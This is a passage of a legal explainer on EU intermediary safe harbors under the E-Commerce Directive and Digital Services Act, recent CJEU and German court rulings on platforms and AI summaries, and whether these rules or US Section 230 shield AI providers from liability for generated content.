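# The EU E-Commerce Directive's safe harbors as a model for AI liability

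## What did the E-Commerce Directive protect, and what did the Digital Services Act keep?

The Electronic Commerce Directive (Directive 2000/31/EC) is a European Union law of June 8, 2000 on online services. Its Articles 12 to 15 limit the liability of companies that transmit, cache or host information supplied by their users. Under these limits, which lawyers call safe harbors, a company is not liable for other people's information as long as it meets certain conditions. In 2022 the EU moved the four articles, with little change, into the Digital Services Act (DSA), which also imposed many new duties on online services. The safe harbors are now one of the models in the debate over who should be liable for what AI systems produce.

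In the late 1990s, the member states had different rules on when an internet company was liable for its customers' material. According to Riordan (2025), in *A Case Study of Judicial-Legislative Interactions*, the European Commission saw these differences as an obstacle to online trade and the growth it expected from that trade. Access providers and web hosts also do not choose or read what their customers send, so they lack the editorial control that makes a newspaper liable for what it prints. Strict liability would have forced hosts to acquire that control, placing a heavy burden on them and on free expression, while complete immunity would have left the victims of illegal content without a remedy. The EU chose a conditional exemption as a middle way. According to van de Kerkhof (2025), in *To Host or Not to Host*, it took the model from section 512 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright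 Act, which protects a host from copyright claims until it learns of the infringement. Section 230, an older US law, protects hosts against most kinds of claims without that condition. The EU kept the condition but applied the exemption to every field of law, not just copyright.

### The four articles

Article 12 covers the "mere conduit", a service, typically an internet access provider, that only transmits users' information or gives access to a network. It is not liable for what passes through its network if it does not initiate the transmission, select the receiver, or select or modify the information. These conditions do not depend on knowledge, so an access provider that learns of a subscriber's illegal traffic does not lose its exemption for that reason alone.

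Article 13 covers caching, which is automatic, temporary storage that makes onward transmission more efficient, such as a copy of a popular web page on a server close to its readers. The provider must not modify the information, must follow the conditions for accessing it and the industry's usual rules for updating it, and must not interfere with lawful technology for measuring its use. It must also delete or block its copy promptly after learning that the original is gone from the network, or that a court or authority has ordered its removal.

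Most of the litigation concerns Article 14, which covers hosting, meaning the storage of information at a user's request. The host is exempt if it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or information, or if, once it has such knowledge, it acts "expeditiously" to remove the material or disable access to it. To be exempt from claims for damages, the host must also be unaware of facts or circumstances that make the illegality apparent. A host that should have recognized the illegality from the facts it knew can therefore owe compensation, whereas criminal liability requires actual knowledge. The exemption does not apply when the user acts under the host's authority or control.

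Article 15 limits what governments can require of providers. Barata, in *Directive 2000/31/EC on Certain Legal Aspects of Information Society Services*, summarizes it as excluding any general obligation, for all three kinds of provider, to monitor the information they transmit or store or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. Without this rule, the hosting exemption would protect hosts very little, because a state could order a host to inspect everything it stores, and the host would then know about all of it.

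None of these articles prevents a court or authority from ordering a provider to end or prevent an infringement. An exempt host may owe no damages for a defamatory post but still be ordered to take it down. A provider that falls outside a safe harbor is not automatically liable, because the exemptions only rule liability out. Whether it is liable depends on other law, mostly national. If a host ignores a complaint about a post, the claimant still has to show that the post was unlawful and that the host is responsible for it under, say, national defamation law. The law firm Matheson, in *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*, lists fault, causation and illegality among the points such a host could still contest.

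### What changed in 2022

The DSA repealed Articles 12 to 15 of the directive and re-enacted them. The rule on mere conduits is now Article 4, caching is Article 5, hosting is Article 6, and the ban on general monitoring is Article 8. The legislature gave its reasons in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede an EU law's binding articles, and Hannes Snellman's *Art. 6 DSA* reproduces most of the relevant ones. According to recital 16, the old framework had allowed new services to emerge and grow and should therefore be kept, but national legislatures and courts had applied it in different ways. The legislature therefore moved these rules from a directive, which each member state had to write into its own law, to a regulation, which applies directly.

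The Digital Services Act made some refinements. Under Article 6, a marketplace now loses its exemption from liability under consumer law when it presents an offer in a way that would lead an average consumer to think the marketplace is the seller. Recital 20 withdraws protection from a provider that deliberately collaborates with a user in illegal activity. Recital 28 lists newer services that may benefit, including search engines, cloud infrastructure and messaging, but only "to the extent that" they qualify as mere conduits, caches or hosts, and it does not assign any of them to a category. Van de Kerkhof reports an academic consensus that the exemptions themselves have not changed.

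The Digital Services Act's additions lie mostly around the safe harbors. Article 7 addresses a reason the directive gave hosts not to look for illegal content. A host that searched its own servers risked its exemption, because it might gain knowledge of illegal content or appear to be an active participant instead of a neutral one. Doing nothing could seem safer. Riordan traces this uncertainty to the case law and describes Article 7, often called the "Good Samaritan" clause, as the legislature's response. Under Article 7, a provider does not lose its exemption solely because it investigates voluntarily, in good faith and with diligence. It must still act on what it finds, since under recital 22 its own investigations can give it actual knowledge.

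Article 16 requires every host to operate a notice-and-action procedure, through which anyone can report content as illegal and the host must decide what to do about it. A notice gives the host knowledge if it is precise and well-founded enough for a diligent operator to identify the illegality, but a general awareness that some users store illegal content does not count as knowledge. The period for prompt removal therefore usually begins with such a notice. Van de Kerkhof argues that platforms comply poorly with Article 16 and that courts should deny the exemption to negligent ones, which would tie the safe harbor more closely to the DSA's new obligations. This is a proposed reading of the law, and it goes against the consensus that van de Kerkhof describes.

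Husovec's *The DSA's Scope Briefly Explained* sorts the duties into four levels. Conduits and caches have very few, plain hosts have some, online platforms that spread users' information to the public have more, and platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have the most. The Commission designated the first 19 of these very large services in April 2023, including two search engines, Google Search and Bing. Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to fundamental rights, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable measures to reduce those risks. These duties concern a company's systems as a whole, so a platform may breach them and still be exempt from liability for a particular user's post.

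### The neutral role

Article 14 does not require a host to be neutral. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) derived that requirement from recital 42 of the directive, which limits the exemptions to activity of "a mere technical, automatic and passive nature", in which the provider has neither knowledge of the information nor control over it. This wording fits hosting poorly because recital 42 refers to transmission and to temporary storage for the sake of transmission, which describes conduits and caches much better than a video site.

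The Court first applied the test to hosting in *Google France* (2010). Louis Vuitton and other trademark owners had sued Google for letting advertisers buy their trademarks as keywords. The Court held that Google could rely on Article 14 for the advertisements it stored if its role was neutral, and that taking payment did not by itself make that role active. The 1709 Blog's *How to be good host* (2010) pointed out that the hosting defense also limits liability for copyright, so the ruling also concerned sites such as YouTube and Facebook.

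In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court held that an online marketplace plays an active role when it helps sellers by optimizing the presentation of their offers or by promoting them. That role gives it knowledge of or control over those offers, so it loses the exemption for them, but not for the rest of the marketplace.

*YouTube and Cyando* (2021) was more favorable to platforms. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a music producer had sued YouTube over recordings that reappeared after being removed, and the publisher Elsevier had sued the operator of a file-hosting service over three books. The Court held that using technology to detect infringing videos does not make a platform active. It also found that indexing, a search function and recommendations based on users' profiles were not enough to give a platform specific knowledge of illegal content. The legislature copied this last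 point into recital 22 of the DSA. By 2022 it was reasonable to think that an ordinary social network with a feed and recommendations was a neutral host.

### Two rulings in the summer of 2026

*Coyote System*, a Grand Chamber judgment of June 16, 2026, unsettled that view. Coyote is a French company whose driving-assistance service relays users' reports of what is happening on the road. A French decree lets the authorities ban such services from rebroadcasting messages that reveal certain police checks, in a limited area and for a limited time. Coyote challenged the decree, partly on the ground that it imposed general monitoring. The French court had not specifically asked about the hosting exemption, as Linklaters' *EU* notes. The Grand Chamber considered it anyway because the ban on general monitoring protects Coyote only if Coyote is an intermediary.

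The Court held that knowledge and control are separate grounds for losing protection. The CJEU's *Monthly Case-Law Digest June 2026* (2026) explains that a provider that controls the information it stores falls outside Article 14, even if automation means that nobody at the company ever becomes aware of it. The provider can exercise this control through an algorithm that fixes in advance the conditions under which information is or is not shown, without intervening in individual cases. A provider can categorize and index information to make it easier to find without losing protection. It loses protection when its algorithm also decides, for the benefit of the company or its service, when and how users' information reaches other people and "in which order of priority". Such a provider also cannot invoke the ban on general monitoring.

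The Court left it to the French judges to decide whether Coyote's algorithm crossed that line. According to De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)*, the algorithm aggregated the reports, filtered out unconfirmed ones and generated traffic information for other drivers. Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the Court, thought that this produced new information rather than merely relaying the old. That distinction bears on AI because generated text is hard to describe as information supplied by a user, but the Court did not adopt it as its test. In *Information society services* (2026), the CJEU's press office announced that providers "are liable for the content and information they control". This overstates the holding, under which such providers lose an exemption but are not necessarily liable.

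The outcome of *AGCOM v Google Ireland*, which a smaller chamber decided on July 16, 2026, depended on what Google knew. The Italian communications regulator, AGCOM, had fined Google €750,000 because five YouTube channels carried videos that broke Italy's ban on promoting gambling, and had ordered the removal of 630 videos. The channels belonged to YouTube's partner program, under which Google shares advertising revenue with creators. Before admitting a channel, Google examines its main theme, its most viewed or newest videos, and data such as titles and descriptions. A court in Lazio had treated Google as an exempt host, and AGCOM appealed.

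Under the full judgment, available in kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026), a platform that comes across an illegal video by chance, or hears of one from a third party, keeps its exemption if it removes the video promptly; otherwise the removal condition in Article 14 would be pointless. Automated detection of illegal content does not forfeit the exemption either, as in *YouTube and Cyando*. The Court treated the partner review differently because it came on top of the standard checks on all videos, served a commercial agreement, and gave Google specific knowledge of the channel's "essential content", whether people or software carried it out. Subject to verification by the Italian court, it concluded that Google could not reasonably have been unaware that the channels were about gambling. The digital rights group EFF objects that this infers knowledge of illegal content from an eligibility check.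 The objection has some merit, since knowing what a channel is about is less than knowing that a given video in it breaks the law, but the difference is small for channels devoted to gambling in a country that bans all gambling advertising.

### How far the rulings reach

Lawyers disagree about *Coyote System*. Linklaters thinks the hosting defense may become "largely nugatory" for many modern platforms, since almost any automatic recommendation or moderation system could forfeit it. The words "in which order of priority" do describe every ranked feed. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU Grand Chamber clarifies the 'coordinated field' and hosting liability* (2026) argues that the implications "should not be overstated", because the Court kept categorization and indexing safe and did not disqualify every use of algorithms. Matheson adds that the Court cited *YouTube and Cyando* without overruling it, so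 basic recommendation should still be compatible with a neutral role. EFF, which fears the ruling's effect on free expression, stresses that the case did not involve a service that ranks posts as social media do. It would limit "control" to intellectual control of the content itself, not its arrangement.

The narrow reading has weak points. *YouTube and Cyando* and recital 22 both concern knowledge, as EFF concedes of the former, and once control is a separate ground, a platform can lose the safe harbor without any knowledge. Much then depends on the phrase "in the interest of the operator or its service", which seems to easily cover a feed designed to keep people watching advertisements. *AGCOM* gives the narrow reading some support. The case was about YouTube, which ranks and recommends on an enormous scale, and the Court repeated its language on algorithms but based its decision on the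 partner review. If ranking alone had been enough, the review would hardly have mattered. This is only suggestive, because the Italian court had asked only about the partner program.

Both rulings interpret the directive, and it is uncertain how far they apply to the DSA because of *Zalando v Commission*, a judgment of September 3, 2025 by the General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice. Zalando, an online fashion shop, sells its own goods alongside those of outside sellers, and the Commission had designated it a very large online platform. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) explains that Zalando claimed an active role because it edits and supplements the sellers' product descriptions. It argued that it was therefore not an intermediary and that the DSA's duties for very large platforms could not apply to it. The General Court disagreed because, according to the CJEU's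 *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025), the information still came at least partly from the sellers, even if Zalando edited or added to it. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court issues judgments on the Digital Services Act* highlights the court's further holding that case law on the directive's safe harbor cannot guide the interpretation of "hosting service" in the DSA. Zalando appealed in November 2025, and according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026), it argues, among other things, that the General Court misapplied the rules on hosting.

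The judgments can be reconciled. Zalando wanted to escape the DSA's duties, and the case did not require a decision on whether it was exempt from liability for a particular listing. A company could be a hosting service subject to those duties and yet be too active to qualify for the exemption, which recital 18 of the DSA still withholds from a provider whose active role gives it knowledge or control. It would be strange if a ranking algorithm meant that a platform was not a hosting service at all, because the largest social networks would then fall outside the rules that the EU wrote for them, including those on recommendation algorithms. But the Court of Justice said in *Coyote System* that a service with such control is not "hosting", and it has yet to explain what follows under the DSA. Even EFF, which thinks the ruling is hard to square with the DSA's structure, doubts that the Court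 would have decided the case differently under the new law.

### Specific and general monitoring

If Coyote is a neutral host after all, its case depends on its other argument, that France was imposing general monitoring. The Court rejected that argument, drawing on *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019). In that case, a Facebook user had insulted the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, and the Austrian courts asked how much they could order Facebook to remove. The Court of Justice allowed an order covering posts identical to the one already found illegal, and posts with essentially the same message, provided the order was specific enough for Facebook to find them with automated tools and without making its own legal assessment. Software may have to scan a great many posts to comply, but the monitoring still counts as specific because the host is looking for a defined item and does not have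 to judge whether what it finds is legal. An order to keep the platform free of all defamation would require general monitoring and would therefore be unlawful.

The French prohibition passed the same test. It concerned certain checks in a given area for a given period, so Coyote could block the relevant reports automatically without studying its users' messages.

Data protection law also limits the safe harbors. In *Russmedia*, a Grand Chamber judgment of December 2, 2025, the Court held that the operator of an online marketplace cannot rely on the directive's exemptions to avoid liability under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, for content that its users post. A host may therefore meet every condition of Article 14, or of its successor in the DSA, and still be liable for how it handles the personal data in an advertisement it did not write.

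## Do the existing safe harbors cover what an AI system generates?

The safe harbors protect a provider only for information that comes from someone else. Article 3 of the DSA defines hosting as storing information "provided by, and at the request of, a recipient of the service", and conduits and caches also handle information that a recipient provides. A chatbot's user provides a prompt, and the system writes the answer. Philipp Hacker and two colleagues wrote in 2023 that users request information from a large generative model but "can hardly be said to provide" it (quoted in Lorente and Gardhouse, *Between search and platform*, 2026).

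The objection is weaker when the user supplies most of the text, as when someone pastes in a paragraph and asks for a translation. In *Zalando*, information that came only partly from outsiders was enough for the DSA's duties to apply. That gives some support for treating a translated or corrected text as the user's, at least for those duties. In most disputes over AI output, however, the user asked an open question and the false claim first appeared in the answer.

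### One false sentence in five places

Suppose an online service holds the sentence "Alder Books tricks its customers into paid subscriptions", and the claim about Alder Books, a fictional publisher, is false. The service's legal position depends on how it came to hold the sentence.

| Where the sentence appears | Safe harbor for the service | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A user stores it in a cloud document | Hosting | The text of Article 6 |
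| A chatbot writes it in a private conversation | Probably none | Inference from the definitions |
| A search engine's AI summary displays it | None | A German regional court, in interim proceedings |
| A user posts the chatbot's answer on a social network | Hosting, if the network's role is neutral | Case law on user posts, extended by inference to AI text |
| A repository stores a model, uploaded by someone else, that can produce it | Probably hosting, for the stored files | Inference |

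The cloud provider stores the user's words at the user's request, whether the user wrote them or copied them from a chatbot. Alder can send the provider a notice, as it could about any other stored file.

In the private conversation, none of the three categories fits the answer. The user did not provide it, and the chatbot's provider did not merely pass it on or keep a temporary copy of it. The provider arguably becomes a host once it saves the answer in the user's chat history, but that would cover the storage at most, and Alder's complaint is about the writing of the answer. The ban on general monitoring probably doesn't cover the writing either, because Article 8 concerns information that intermediaries transmit or store. If so, a state could require the provider to screen the chatbot's answers without breaching that article. Whether Alder could sue over a false statement to a single reader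 would depend on national law.

When the user posts the chatbot's answer on a social network, the user supplies the content. The network is in the same position as for any other post, so it may lose the exemption if its algorithm gives it the kind of control described in *Coyote System*. The user is responsible for the post, and the network's exemption does not cover the chatbot's provider for generating the answer.

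The position is different if the chatbot itself posts its output. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly replies to X users from its own account. On September 23, 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI over Grok's false claim that the German campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated the claim as xAI's own because it appeared on an account xAI ran.

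Repositories such as Hugging Face store model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, which users upload. The files are information provided by users, so hosting is the natural category. Deciding when the repository knows of something illegal is much harder. A notice that a model once produced a false sentence about Alder does not show that the file itself is unlawful, because the file may not contain the sentence in any recognizable form and other users may never get the same answer. A notice would be stronger if someone had deliberately trained the model to defame Alder. If the repository also lets visitors run the model on its servers, it generates answers itself and is in much the same position as a chatbot's provider.

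### Munich: the summary as Google's own content

The third case in the table is close to a real one. On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I ruled on a claim by two affiliated publishing companies against Google (LG München I, 2026). When someone typed the name of the publishers' online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026, the suggested search produced an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its ordinary results. The overview began with "Yes", accused the shop of dubious business practices, linked the publishers to companies they had no connection with, and advised readers on what to do. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

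The publishers sent Google a formal demand on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. About three weeks later, Google asked them for more information. By the time of the judgment, the search produced a different text, which warned readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

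Google argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information automatically. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a search engine has to act only once it receives notice of an obvious violation. The court gave two reasons: a search engine cannot reasonably check the pages it lists, and the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich court found that neither reason applied, because Google can compare an Overview with the pages it is based on without contacting their owners, and people can find what they need through ordinary links.

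The court also found that the Overview summarized and assessed the results in its own words, under headings that none of the sources used. Most importantly, the Overview made claims that none of the linked pages made. The judges attributed these claims to Google because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users, and alone had influence over its algorithms. They concluded that Google was not acting merely as a host and could not rely on Article 6(1) of the DSA.

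Google also argued that readers could check the summary against the links, and that sensible users know they should. The judges answered that a speaker is usually liable for a false statement even if listeners could have disproved it. They compared the Overview to a newspaper's front page, which can defame someone even if the article inside corrects the impression. They added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

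The reasoning is strongest on the victim's remedies. When an ordinary search result is defamatory, the victim can sue the website that published it. Here no website had made the claim, so the victim could sue only Google. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a false claim that took some research to disprove could stay up indefinitely.

The ruling, though, is only an interim decision by a court of first instance, and Google said in June that it planned to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026). Because the publishers had complained, the judges left open whether a provider must check an Overview only after a complaint. A form of notice and action could therefore survive for AI summaries in German law, even without the DSA's exemption. The publishers also obtained an injunction, not damages. The court noted that Article 6 allows injunctions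 even against an exempt host, so its finding on the safe harbor was arguably not needed for the result. A claim for damages would be a better test of whether the safe harbor applies.

The decision also leaves unclear how its reasoning applies to deployers. Suppose a bank puts another company's chatbot on its website, and the chatbot tells a customer that Alder Books is a fraud. The bank introduced the chatbot and offers it to users, but has little influence over the underlying model. The Munich court relied on both offering the tool and influencing the model, and did not have to say which matters more. German courts also ask whether a reasonable user would think the company had taken responsibility for the content, and a customer who talks to "the bank's assistant" may well think so. Either way, the bank would struggle to claim a safe harbor, because the statement came from its own tool and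 not from a user.

### Berlin: the summary as a search format

Four days later, in *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026), another German court, LG Berlin II, refused an injunction over the same feature. A company from a perfume group had complained that AI Overviews and AI Mode, a conversational version of the search engine, listed cheap imitations of its perfumes when users asked for "scent twins". It argued that this infringed its trademarks and was unfair competition.

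A company infringes an EU trademark only if it uses the mark itself. It must have some control over the use, and the use must be part of its own commercial communication. The Berlin Regional Court II found neither. It thought that a reasonably attentive user would recognize the texts as a new format for search results and would not expect the search engine to create content of its own. The texts depended on what third parties had published, and nothing suggested that the search engine favored its advertisers. The court rejected the unfair competition claim mainly because a search engine and a perfume seller are not competitors.

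The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* presents the two rulings as contradictory. The law firm SKW Schwarz disagrees in *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), noting that the perfume texts largely kept to the linked results, whereas the Munich summary added accusations of its own. The legal questions were different too. A search engine could be responsible for a summary without infringing the trademarks in it, just as a magazine that compares perfumes is the author of its comparison but does not use the brands to sell its own goods. The Berlin judges did not discuss the DSA, and the perfume company had expressly said that its case was not about a failure to act on notice.

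The outcomes are therefore compatible, but the two courts describe the technology differently. The Munich court said that only Google had influence over the algorithms, while the Berlin court said that the search engine had no decisive influence on what the text said. A court will have to choose between these descriptions when an AI summary accurately repeats a defamatory web page. *Coyote System*, which came after both rulings, supports the Munich view because it treats an algorithm as a form of control when the company sets its conditions in advance.

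The Court of Justice has yet to rule on generative AI. Its first case on the subject, *Like Company v Google*, concerns copyright. Like Company, a Hungarian company that runs web portals, claims that Google's Gemini chatbot reproduced its articles and made them available to the public between June 2023 and May 2024. The Hungarian court hearing the dispute asked, among other things, whether a chatbot's provider counts as reproducing an article when the chatbot displays all or part of it in an answer.

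Advocate General Szpunar, who also advised the Court in *Coyote System*, delivered his opinion on November 3, 2026. He thinks that retrieving press articles in real time and reusing them in answers can infringe publishers' rights in certain circumstances, according to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He considers the questions about training inadmissible, partly because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on the company's articles. The opinion is not binding, according to EconoTimes' *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026). If the judges follow it, they will decide who uses a press article, but not whether a safe harbor covers the answer. Still, a finding that the provider itself reproduces the article would make it harder to argue that the answer is someone else's information.

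### ChatGPT as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function each month, more than three times the threshold for designation. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because many conversations involve no web search.

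It is unclear how far the designation applies to those conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, thinks the chatbot's own risks, such as emotional dependency, fall outside the strictest duties.

The designation does not give ChatGPT a safe harbor. The DSA counts search engines as intermediary services but assigns them to none of the three safe harbors. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to name search engines separately and give them the caching exemption, but the final text left this out. The Commission has therefore classified ChatGPT's search function as an intermediary service without settling which exemption, if any, applies to it.

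Lorente and Gardhouse, writing six months before the designation, try to fill this gap. They argue that search engines are hosts because they store users' queries to provide search histories and personalized results. ChatGPT would be a host for the same reason, since it stores prompts so that a conversation can continue. It would also be an online platform, because paying users can create custom GPTs and publish them for any registered user. These are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and uploaded files. Lorente and Gardhouse therefore describe ChatGPT as a hybrid of a search engine and a platform.

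The argument works well for custom GPTs. If a user writes "Alder Books tricks its customers" into the instructions of a public GPT, OpenAI stores that sentence at the user's request, just as a social network stores a post. The argument is less convincing for prompts and queries. Lorente and Gardhouse say that users implicitly request storage by using a service that depends on it. On that reading, many websites that remember what visitors type would be hosts, and the words "at the request of" would exclude very little. They also count ChatGPT without web access as a search engine because, they argue, a model's parameters work somewhat like an index. But an index leads back to particular pages, and they acknowledge that nobody can trace what a model has learned to specific sources.

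Most importantly, Lorente and Gardhouse concede that outputs do not meet the definition of hosting, and they doubt whether the logic of the safe harbors still makes sense for systems that produce their own content. They want to bring ChatGPT under the DSA's duties, not to protect OpenAI from lawsuits. If they are right, OpenAI would have a hosting exemption for what users type and upload, but no exemption for what ChatGPT writes back.

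### Would a platform label have brought immunity?

The Commission could have designated ChatGPT as a very large online platform instead of a search engine. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, that designation "would have handed OpenAI a liability shield", because platform law protects companies that host other people's content.

The Commission's designation of a platform determines which duties the company has. Article 6 determines whether a host is exempt from liability, and it applies to hosts of every size. A designated platform must still meet the conditions of Article 6, the first of which is that a user provided the information. YouTube is a designated platform, but Google probably could not claim the exemption for the gambling channels in *AGCOM v Google Ireland*. ChatGPT's answers would not meet the first condition, however the Commission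 designated the service.

The Next Web has a point, because if the Commission had treated a chatbot as a platform for user content, OpenAI could have cited this in court as a sign that answers belong to users. But a civil court would still have had to apply Article 6 itself. The search-engine label does not rule out protection either, since OpenAI could use Lorente and Gardhouse's argument to claim the exemption for stored prompts. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor whom The Next Web cites, describes ChatGPT as part search engine, part platform and part publisher of its own content. Only the publisher role corresponds to the sentence about Alder Books, and the DSA has no category for that role.

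### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems and models, neither extends the safe harbors to AI providers nor takes them away from anyone who qualifies, because Article 2(5) leaves the DSA's rules on intermediary liability unaffected. The Munich court also found that the Act did not help the publishers, since the only relevant remedy was a complaint to a market surveillance authority, which does not affect ordinary lawsuits.

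Three recitals of the AI Act deal with its overlap with the DSA. Recital 119 says that AI systems may be provided as intermediary services or as parts of them, and that the DSA should be read in a technology-neutral way. Its example is a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites and combines the results into a single answer. This supports the Commission's designation of ChatGPT, and OpenAI might also cite it to argue that its search answers deserve an intermediary's protection. But the recital is about what kind of service a chatbot is. It does not make the text of an answer "information provided by a user", and a recital cannot override the definitions in the articles.

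Recital 120 connects the AI Act's rules on marking AI-generated content to the duty of very large platforms and search engines to limit the risks of spreading it. Recital 118 currently matters more to OpenAI in practice. When a company builds a model into a designated search engine, the DSA's risk rules apply to that model. Regulators should then presume that the company has met the corresponding duties under the AI Act, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. The presumption covers only regulatory duties, so OpenAI could not use it as a defense if Alder Books sued.

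## How does US Section 230 differ, and does it protect AI companies?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (47 USC § 230) dates from 1996. The year before, a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. The ruling discouraged moderation, as the EU's hosting rules later did. Congress responded with a much broader rule than the EU's. Under Section 230(c)(1), no provider or user of an "interactive computer service", such as a website, shall "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. A company that helps create a text can therefore lose its immunity for that text, even if someone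 else wrote most of it.

Section 230 immunity does not depend on what the host knows. Kenneth Zeran complained to America Online (AOL) about anonymous posts that falsely linked him to offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing. He sued because AOL was slow to remove them. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled for AOL, reasoning that liability after notice would push services to delete whatever anyone complained about.

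| | EU hosting rules | Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of notice | A precise, well-founded notice gives the host knowledge | None |
| Need to remove | Yes, promptly, to keep the exemption | None |
| Injunctions | Possible even against an exempt host | Mostly barred |
| Excluded fields | Data protection law | Intellectual property, federal crimes, communications privacy, some sex-trafficking claims |
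| Voluntary moderation | Good-faith searches do not in themselves forfeit the exemption | Good-faith removal of objectionable material does not create civil liability |
| Monitoring duties | States may not impose general monitoring | No express ban, but the immunity blocks most claims that a host should have monitored |

A user might write on a social network that Alder Books tricks its customers. In Europe, if Alder complains, the network must act if the post is clearly illegal. In the US, the network can leave the post up, and Alder can sue only the user. Even if Alder wins, the network may not have to remove the post. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that Yelp did not have to obey an order to remove reviews that a lower court had found defamatory. PolicyRisk's *Title 47, §230* notes that states cannot enforce laws that conflict with Section 230, so they cannot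 legislate around this.

As in the EU, a company that Section 230 does not protect is not automatically liable. In *Section 230*, an overview for Congress, Brannon and Holmes (2024) observe that the First Amendment might still defeat some claims over hosted speech, though it probably protects less than the statute does.

### The copyright safe harbor

Because Section 230 excludes intellectual property, copyright claims come under section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 law that served as the EU's model. Section 512 protects four activities: transmitting material, caching it, storing it at a user's direction, and referring users to it through tools such as search engines. The EU has counterparts to the first three. An American host must remove infringing material promptly after a valid notice or once it knows of the infringement, and it needs a policy for expelling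 repeat infringers. General awareness is not enough here either. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) cites two appeals court rulings that required knowledge of specific infringements.

Generative models fit these four categories poorly, as they do the EU's three. A chatbot that reproduces a page of a novel is not merely relaying, caching or storing it for a user, and its developer chooses the training data. The search category can cover the links below an AI summary but not the summary itself. Takedown is also awkward because, as Henderson and colleagues point out, ChatGPT writes most of its text anew for each query, so there is usually no stored copy to remove.

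On one view, copyright law and Section 230 give designers opposite incentives, because a system that keeps close to other people's text has a stronger claim to immunity from defamation suits but a weaker claim to fair use, the US exception for certain unlicensed copying.

### A quotation, a summary and an invention

Courts decide whether a service helped to "develop" information by asking whether it contributed materially to what makes the information unlawful. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website matched people looking for shared housing and required them to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the site had no immunity for asking these questions or for using the answers to match people, because it had built the alleged discrimination into its service. The site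 remained immune for what users wrote in an open text box.

Suppose a blog accuses Alder Books of tricking its customers, and a chatbot quotes the accusation word for word. The blogger supplied everything that makes the sentence defamatory, so the chatbot's provider has a strong claim to immunity. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), another appeals court protected Google on similar grounds after a search snippet ran a man's name together with words about child indecency from an unrelated case listed beside his. Henderson and colleagues still think that immunity fails when the harm comes from the false context a system gives a quotation. Their example is a system that answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting a medical website's list of things *not* to do. *O'Kroley* suggests that courts may tolerate some misleading excerpts, but presenting a warning as advice reverses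 what the source said.

A summary is harder to classify. If the chatbot rewords the blog's accusation but keeps its meaning, the illegality still comes from the blogger. If the blogger wrote only that some customers had found the subscription terms confusing, and the summary accuses Alder of tricking people, the chatbot's change makes the text defamatory. *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016) gives providers some help because the Ninth Circuit held that Yelp did not become the author of users' reviews by averaging their star ratings, though an average adds no new accusation. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) warns that AI summaries of user reviews may count as new content.

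When a chatbot invents an accusation, no one else has supplied the part that makes it unlawful. Henderson and colleagues note that systems that retrieve web pages before answering can still invent accusations, and that their citations may increase the harm by making an invented claim seem to come from a real source. The AI Overview in the Munich case did much the same.

### Is any generated text someone else's information?

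The simplest argument against immunity is that generative AI creates content. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, and the two legislators who drafted Section 230, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, have said it should not cover chatbots. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that if the plaintiff can prove the false claim did not exist before the chatbot produced it, courts should reject the defense that the chatbot only remixed its training data.

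The argument for immunity rests on the text that other people supply, through training data and prompts. Models sometimes repeat their training data verbatim, and legal scholar Jess Miers has argued that their dependence on other people's text brings them within Section 230. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who criticize the *Bouck* ruling discussed below, argue that generated content depends on user input and that the tool is neutral because it works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful.

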